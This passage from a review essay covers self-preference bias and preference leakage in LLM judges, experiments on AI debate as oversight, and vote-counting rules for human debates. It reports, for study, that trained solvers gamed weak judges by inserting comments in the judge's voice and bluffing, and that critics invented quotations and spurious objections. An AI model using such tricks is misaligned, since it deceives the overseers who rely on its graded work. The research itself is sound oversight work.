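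Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the setups of four earlier studies, which covered mathematics, programming, multiple-choice questions, translation and other tasks. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task in their main results, 28 still showed statistically significant self-preference. The four combinations involving news summaries, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the judge, no longer showed any.

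The paper also describes a figure of 89.6% in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the findings that stay significant cover 89.6% of all the self-preference measured. The main text attributes 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, which would leave only about a tenth as self-preference. The detailed results support the main text. Across the 50 combinations that remain when the news summaries are left out, average measured bias fell from about 39 percentage points to about 5. The reductions in individual combinations averaged 89.6%, and some exceeded 100% because the judge turned out to prefer other models' wrong answers to its own.

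The remaining bias varies by judge. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, the excess was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen2.5 72B, but only 3 for Qwen2.5 3B and −13 for Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, though not on every task, and some of these comparisons used few questions. For example, the 20-point excess on mathematics is based on the 20 questions that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong.

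One objection to the test is that two wrong answers may not be equally convincing. A good solution with a careless slip at the end will attract more votes than nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately using only models of similar ability, and got broadly similar results. Some replacements came from models in the judge's family, so family bias could have been hiding self-preference, but excluding those replacements made little difference.

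### How far the two papers conflict

The two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Pombal and colleagues had already made a similar correction. They divide by the judge's error rate on other models' failures, so a judge that only guesses gets a ratio of 1. Roytburg and colleagues' criticism applies to studies that don't make this comparison.

The results are even closer when put on the same scale. Across Roytburg and colleagues' 50 combinations, judges gave about 39% of the vote to their own wrong answers and 34% to other models' wrong answers, a ratio of roughly 1.14. The median of Pombal and colleagues' 12 ratios was about 1.07 on IFEval and 1.44 on LiveCodeBench. In both papers, the typical judge has a modest bias and a few have a large one.

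The papers differ in how closely they match the outputs they compare. Roytburg and colleagues always compare two wrong answers to the same question, while Pombal and colleagues' main ratio compares failures on different problems. GPT-5's results on tests that both models failed come closest to combining the two methods, and the bias remained large in those results. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 as a judge, and most of their judges were older open models, so their results can't show whether GPT-5's ratio would hold up under their method.

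### Adjusting for human ratings

Both papers rely mainly on answers known to be wrong. For ordinary questions with better and worse answers, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the source, and the same nine models then rated the answers too. The researchers fitted a formula that in simplified form is:

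judge's score = judge's general leniency + b × human score + self-bonus + family bonus

The self-bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus applies only to answers from related models. In the paper's example, scores run from 0 to 1, there is no general leniency, b is 0.8 and the self-bonus is 0.25. If people give the judge's answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5) and its own 0.65 (0.40 + 0.25).

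The real bonuses were far smaller. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mostly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the self-bonus was around 0.02, about as large as the gap between their scores. Nearly all the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so even a bias this small could reverse the order of the two models.

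This method works only if the human ratings measure quality well. The three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers are better in ways the raters missed, the formula will count a deserved high score as bias. The same happens if the judge and the raters apply different criteria. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human ratings with the average ratings of models from other families, which makes rater error a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out preferences shared across model families.

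### Judges that mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided human ratings by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

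Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. To measure self-preference, the researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer in 74% of comparisons against a baseline of 43%, a difference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, choosing its own answer in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a difference of −23 points.

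Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero. Llama 3.2 3B scored about zero because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it, so a score near zero isn't always a sign of fairness.

The method's weak point is its definition of equal quality, which depends on the preferences of two other models. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, focusing on close cases, and agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs. Yang and colleagues also say that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general preference for a style. That seems wrong, because the baseline counts each pair of outside answers in both directions. If a judge favors bulleted lists, that preference cancels out in the baseline but still raises the judge's score when its own answers use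 them. The method therefore measures a preference for answers like the judge's own, whatever the reason.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias for or against its own work depended on the task. When judging failed programs, it passed its own 1.78 times as often as other models'. It was neutral on IFEval's simple instructions and marked down its own answers to everyday questions. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's self-preference on one benchmark and use the result to correct scores on another.

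Smaller checks in other fields also gave mixed results. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave the smaller Qwen model a win rate 2.8 points lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to give their own families lower failure rates, though that check didn't adjust for differences in quality. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, every judge favoured itself to some degree.

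### Judges grading models trained on their outputs

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's outputs. Developers often train models on text from a stronger model, and that stronger model may later grade the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study this bias, which they call preference leakage, in a paper of the same name. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: the two are the same model, one was made by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or both belong to the same family.

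GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, which produced three "student" models that differed only in their teacher. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of both models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that the students wouldn't already have learned another model's style. The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged the students' answers in pairs.

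The leakage score measures how much two teachers disagree in favour of their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above the average. If Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, the score is 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. A score of zero means only that the two judges agreed on average. If GPT-4o and Llama both favored the same student's style, the method wouldn't detect it.

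Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The data came from a student of the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
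| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The bias passed from the judge through one student to the next with little loss. It was much weaker between models in the same family. The researchers suggest this is because models from older series have less in common with the teacher. But the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also less capable, and less consistent verdicts could have lowered the score.

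The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell to 5.2% when the teacher only picked the better of two answers during training, and to −2.7% when the student only saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. When the researchers mixed the teacher's answers with text from people or other models, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared. To rule out this bias, an evaluator would need to know what a model was trained on, which most developers don't disclose.

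### What might cause the bias

A judge could favour models from its own family simply because they make the same mistakes it does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. They had the models answer each question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. From the multiple-choice answers, they measured each model's accuracy and how much more often it gave the same answers as the judge, including the same wrong ones, than their accuracy would predict. Each judge then marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

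All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%. These are correlations, so something else that similar models share, such as writing style, may contribute. But the result makes sense if the judge works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches it. Two models that make the same mistake would then mark each other's wrong answers as right.

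This could also happen between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A judge from an unrelated company may therefore still be biased towards one of the contestants.

Self-recognition is another possible cause. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Recognition may not have caused the leniency, because a judge may be more likely to claim a program that looks right to it.

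Preference leakage does not seem to depend on judges recognizing their students' answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, judges identified those answers at about chance level. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing differences in formatting had almost the same effect. Judges may therefore reward a familiar way of writing without being able to identify its source.

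In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but the model still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

None of these experiments examined what developers intended when they trained their judges. Shared mistakes and a familiar style could make a judge favour models from its own family without anyone planning it. Deliberately training the judge to favour them could produce similar scores, so biased scores aren't evidence of intent.

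## Experiments on AI debates with a known right answer

When two copies of the same model debate each other, a judge's bias towards its own model family favours both sides equally. The judge can still pick the wrong side because that side wrote more, spoke first or sounded more confident. To count such mistakes, researchers hold debates on questions with an answer key and hide the key from the judge. Code then compares each verdict with the key.

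The answer key also has to be right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they dropped three sets of programming and mathematics problems because too many of the reference answers were wrong. In one set, they used the debates themselves to find tests that didn't match the task description.

### Letting code check the quotations

Khan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, with models that are now old. The questions were about science-fiction stories, usually about 7,000 tokens long. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The researchers kept only questions that every human reader had answered correctly with the full story and enough time. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn.

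| Judge | Sees only the question | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right about 93% of the time. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments for each turn and having another model choose the most convincing. This made the judge less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debates, because there it helped the side with the right answer more.

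The debaters could quote the story, and software told the judge which quotations were genuine. To measure how much this helped the judge, Khan and colleagues reran the debates without quotations, and then with only quotations. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story to support it. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, because the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

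When human judges picked the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater defending the right one had argued weakly, often with poorly chosen quotations. Code can check that a quotation appears in the story, but not whether the debater left out a better one.

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges. The judges preferred longer arguments, even when the longer ones were worse, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They were also overconfident. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave more than 98% confidence to its verdict both before and after a swap reversed it. Finally, the judges sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. The researchers limited the first two biases by capping the length of arguments and having the models judge every debate with the answers in both orders.

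Debate looks useful in this design partly because the judge starts without the evidence, so any method that pointed the judge to the right passages would have helped. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Most of the later experiments show the judge everything the debaters can see, so debate can help only by making the judge better at checking that material.

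### Training with a judge, a critic or an answer key

Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments is a mild form of pressure. Training is a much stronger one, because a model can gradually learn behaviour it would almost never have shown at the start. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested debate by training a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems in three different ways.

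In the first setup, the model wrote a solution and a judge voted on whether the final answer was right. In the second, a copy of the model wrote a short critique before the judge voted, and both copies kept learning. In the third, code replaced the judge and compared the solver's answer with the reference. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never trained. On its own, it solved about 67% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

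| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Code with the answer key | 77.3% |

The model's score with the code-checked reward, 77.3, shows roughly how much it could have learned from a perfect grader. With the judge alone, it scored 72.6, which is 4.7 points lower. Adding a critic raised the score to 74.7, a gain of 2.1 points. That is about 45% of the gap, which matches the share Kenton and colleagues report as recovered.

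The 45% figure is uncertain because it rests on three training runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and only one with the answer key. Chance variation in that single run would change it. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but this estimate treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and the researchers acknowledge that it is overconfident. They also needed the answer key to find the peak. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training, so what happened after the peak matters more.

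### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined, while its reward, the share of the judge's votes it won, kept growing. Training reinforces whatever wins votes, and early on this was mostly better mathematics. Later, exploiting the judge's mistakes became an easier way to win votes, and these tricks replaced some of the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues read some of the solutions to identify the tricks and found that the solver had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. One such comment, from runs with an even weaker judge, read "The judge is convinced". The solver also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem was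 flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Tricks like these work on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. This may explain why the solver scored much higher on its training problems than on new ones when graded with the answer key, but showed a smaller gap when graded by a model judge. The smaller gap partly reflected a judge that was equally easy to fool on both sets, although developers usually take a small gap as a good sign.

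With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. The solver didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts. Part of this stability may come from slower training, because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But the solver and critic seem to have largely stopped improving against each other about 40% of the way through, so training hadn't just ended before the hacking could begin. A run with the judge alone at the same reduced rate would help to separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

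Two other changes to the judge-only setup made the results worse. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline more steeply afterward.

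### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic earned the votes that the solver lost, so it gained by persuading the judge that a correct solution was wrong. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. In a separate post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A solver that loses whatever it writes gets little feedback it can learn from. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this.

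The 150-word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. It also didn't make the critic honest. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whichever instructions it was given. Kenton and colleagues found critiques full of bold type and capital letters in which the critic demanded a verdict against the solver.

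The researchers regard some dishonesty by the critic as acceptable, because after training a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. This forces the solver to write a solution that can withstand attack. But the collapse without a word limit shows that a critic's dishonesty can also ruin the solver's training.

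The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward it for classifying them, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. A capable critic is therefore of limited use if the judge can't recognise a good objection.

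In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffing, often inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. A string match like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment would have exposed the invented quotations immediately, since the solution was available for comparison.

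### Critics that learned to hack the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another team's experiment from about the same time, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the judge became less accurate, rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first say that the solution seemed correct and then attack it harshly in its final turn.

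The solver was able to keep improving under a judge that rejected nearly everything because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. The solver can still learn from these comparisons if the judge rejects correct attempts slightly less often than wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, all the attempts get the same score and the solver learns nothing from comparing them.

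The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why judge hacking fell over time in one and rose in the other. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. They believe the other team restricted how much its solver could write while reasoning because the solver could already do most of the problems. Their own experiment also used more capable models and a tighter limit on the critic. They don't claim that their approach eliminates judge hacking, and they expect debate training with current models to lead to it unless something restrains the players.

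It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two sides must train together. But they also cite an experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

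Without any training, a critic helps some judges but not others. Elasky and colleagues paired five strong models with weaker judges from the same families. The strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A copy of the model, acting as the critic, then read the solution and decided whether to agree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments. In the consultancy version, the model defended its solution with no critic.

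The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how well the judge identifies right solutions and the other how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table, based on a review of debate transcripts, show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

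| Strong model and judge | Score, solution only | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B (code) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-oss 120B and 20B (code) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
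| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B (code) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the false negative rate. The critic gave the judge a concrete reason to reject a wrong solution, such as an input on which the program failed.

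According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded in the pairings that met two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without help, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the argument instead of testing it. Since neither of these pairings met either condition, the experiment can't show whether missing just one would make debate fail. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so the conditions may partly reflect general ability.

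The second condition looks weaker in light of the team's later post. Elasky and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5 35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because problems that fool a critic are also harder for the judge, but the researchers conclude that the judge was likely just approving whatever the critic said. In the transcript review, this same judge had checked the solution in 98% of its correct verdicts, so it seems a judge can check a solution superficially and still agree with the critic.

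The post adds three pairings on mathematics and counts debate as better than consultancy in two. But consultancy was easy to beat there, because every judge did worse after reading a model's defence of its own solution than after reading the solution alone. GPT-oss 20B scored 0.68 with consultancy and 0.75 with debate, but it also scored 0.75 with the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with the solution alone, rising from 0.64 to 0.69. For an evaluator who currently shows a judge only the solution, that is the relevant comparison, and by that measure debate helped in four of the eight pairings.

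A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if both judges were guessing, because the metric rewards a balanced mix of verdicts and consultancy pushes the judge towards approval. Elasky and colleagues responded with balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this flaw. By that measure, debate still gained 13 to 14 points in the three original pairings and about 6 in the two on mathematics. The commenter also argued that the setup is an assisted grader rather than a debate, because the critic is free to agree. The researchers accept that their format isn't adversarial. It avoids the false objections that trained critics learned to make, but it doesn't test whether a judge could withstand them.

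Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference in the successful pairings. When outputs are graded one at a time, a judge that sees the solution and one independent critique would therefore do as well as one that sees a full debate, with less computation. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver helped only with their weakened judge and a critic that had learned to bluff, so a reply may help more when the critic is less honest.

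### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared people with models as judges of debates on 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known science and technology. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers made sure that about half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

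| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant, but the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not (p = 0.068). People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Claude Sonnet 4 also got significantly worse with a consultant, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was no worse for it than questioning a consultant.

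Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people but not weaker models. This comparison is difficult because the two groups started with different accuracy. If a debate turned 40% of wrong verdicts into right ones and 10% of right verdicts into wrong ones for every judge, a judge who started at 41% would lose about 4 points, gain about 24 and end near 61%. A judge who started at 85% would lose 8.5 points, gain 6 and end at 82.5%. The debate would lower the second judge's accuracy even though both judges responded to it in the same way. People also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so becoming unsure would have been enough to raise their score, and their 57.6% after debate is not far above guessing.

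To put the models in a similar position, the researchers instructed each one to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. This brought most of them to about 50% accuracy before the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Debate can therefore correct some models. But a model told to believe something false may stick to it because it is following instructions, unlike a person who is mistaken.

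The study also had small groups of people read the debate and then vote without discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy further. It could lower accuracy among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, because judges in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they had the right answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%.

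### Rhetoric in detective cases

Human judges also have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one debater used a manipulative technique: repeating an early impression so that it would stick, giving longer arguments, using logical fallacies or adding technical jargon. The researchers assigned each technique sometimes to the debater that was right and sometimes to the one that was wrong.

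On average, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any single technique. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had been manipulated, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% against 63%).

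Before showing the debates to anyone, the researchers had six language models judge each manipulated one. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric already known to work on a model, and ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training also selects for whatever moves the judge, so a trained debater might well use rhetoric like that in the screened debates. The result also suggests that tricks found by testing on models can work on people.

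A bigger problem is that the opponent never got to answer the manipulation. To keep everything else the same, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent was still replying to the original argument and couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The case for debate depends on such replies. The experiment shows that rhetoric works on people when nobody challenges it, but not how much of that effect would remain if the opponent could respond. It also had no consultancy version, so it can't show whether people are more easily manipulated in a debate than without one.

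Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an advantage for the first speaker, but the speaking order was fixed within each story. The comparison is therefore between two stories in which the side accusing the culprit spoke first and two others in which it spoke second, and the second pair may have had a more convincing innocent suspect. Running the same story in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did for their model judges, would have settled this.

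Other experiments suggest instead that the second speaker has an advantage. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because an earlier study had found that judges favoured the second speaker, and Kenton and colleagues say that their critic benefited from seeing the solution before attacking it. The first and second speakers' advantages may be separate effects, since the first can shape how the judge sees the case and the second can adapt to what the first has said. In the detective debates, the second speaker lost some of its advantage because its speeches didn't respond to the manipulated version of the case.

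### Why results on checkable questions may not carry over

Longer arguments won more votes from model judges in 2024, a critic without a word limit made training fail in 2026, and length had the largest estimated effect on human judges of the detective cases. The effect of length on judges doesn't seem to depend on the task, so a debate about an essay or a research plan would probably need a word limit too. The benefits of debate are less certain to carry over to those tasks.

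On checkable tasks, the judge can often work out the answer itself. The judge in the mathematics experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, and Elasky and colleagues say their successful judges worked through the solution. When a debate is about which of two policies does more good, the judge can't calculate the answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive or flattering arguments would then be much harder to tell from sound ones. A judge that can solve the problem also has less need for the debate, so an experiment with such a judge doesn't fully test the situation debate was designed for.

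The detective cases suggest that checkable evidence also matters within a single task. Judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges whose explanations didn't cite any. Liu and colleagues note that this is only an association, and careful readers may be more likely to mention such evidence. But it fits with the 2024 experiment, in which the judge did best when given verified quotations and no arguments.

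Researchers also used the answer key to make debate work. Kenton and colleagues knew that unlimited critiques ruined the solver's training because they could see its accuracy collapse. Without the key, they would have seen only that the critic was winning more often, which could equally mean that it had become better at finding real errors. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate, which also requires a key.

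To extend the work to tasks that code can't check, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of the answer key. That would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge but miss any that fool both. The detective debates suggest that such tricks exist, since rhetoric chosen for its effect on language models also swayed people.

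## Scoring debates that have no agreed right answer

Most debates outside the laboratory are about policies or values and have no answer key. Code can still count an audience's votes, add up the money listeners give to a cause, enforce a time limit and check a quotation. But a person or model has to judge whether an argument is good, whether a reply is relevant and whether a speaker has treated the other side fairly.

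### Counting votes

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes before and after. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes a rule under which the side whose share of the vote rises more wins. Suppose 100 voters split 40 for and 60 against before the debate, then 48 for and 52 against after it. A program that subtracts each side's first count from its second declares For the winner, with a gain of eight votes. Open to Debate (2022), the American series formerly called Intelligence Squared, reports that opinion in its debates moved towards the winner by an average of 10.3 percentage points.

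The other side could object that most of the audience still agrees with it. It could also ask which side converted the larger share of its opponents, but the totals don't show this, because voters may have moved in both directions. The table compares two ways of reaching the same totals of 48 and 52.

| Counting rule | 8 switch to For, none to Against | 28 switch to For, 20 to Against |
|---|---|---|
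| Most votes gained | For (+8) | For (+8) |
| Most votes at the end | Against (52 to 48) | Against (52 to 48) |
| Larger share of opponents converted | For (13% to 0%) | Against (50% to 47%) |

If each side converted 40% of its opponents, For would gain 24 votes and lose 16, which again gives 48 and 52. So For can win by eight votes without being any more persuasive, because it had more opponents to convert.

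*Winning a Debate*, an online analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, found six in which one side won over a larger share of both its opponents and the undecided voters than the other side did, but lost under the official rule. In one of them, a 2018 debate on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience supported the motion at the start and 25% opposed it. The For side converted 44% of its opponents, lost 26% of its own supporters to them, and did better among the undecided. But it lost because its total fell by one point while the other side's rose by ten.

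Each rule seems to favour a particular starting position. Counting only the final votes favours the initially popular side. Counting votes gained may favour the unpopular side, since Against won six of the seven debates in which For started with at least 60%. Counting the share converted tends to favour the popular side, and sides that started with at least half the vote nearly always won. On Econlib, a debater who had just won by votes gained called that rule deeply flawed, because someone who defends a position that nobody holds at the start can't lose. That is true only if the opponent has no undecided voters to win over.

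Voters can also cheat by voting against their own side before the debate and for it afterwards, so that they look like converts. Before one debate, which the negative side won by 2.43 points, someone on that side had publicly suggested gaming the vote. The organiser, Gene Epstein, wrote in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that he had no evidence this changed the outcome, but he still marked the result as open to question.

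The scoring rules gave different results in February 2019, when IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Natarajan won because support for his side rose from 13% to 30%, Synced (2019) reported. But 62% of the audience still agreed with the machine's side afterwards, according to *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019), a report in the student newspaper Felix. Almost 60% also said the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge, compared with 20% for Natarajan.

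These counts don't show whether subsidising preschools is a good policy, and they may not measure debating skill very well either. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) scored AI debaters by how far they shifted people's opinions, and found that when both sides argued reasonably well, audiences relied more on what they already believed about the motion.

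### Rewarding the side with more evidence

A counting rule can get closer to the truth if the debaters' evidence is checkable. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past minimum wage increases mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know every case, but each wants a different answer, and the politician has time to check only a few cases. Both economists can easily find a few that support them, so those cases alone don't show which answer is right.

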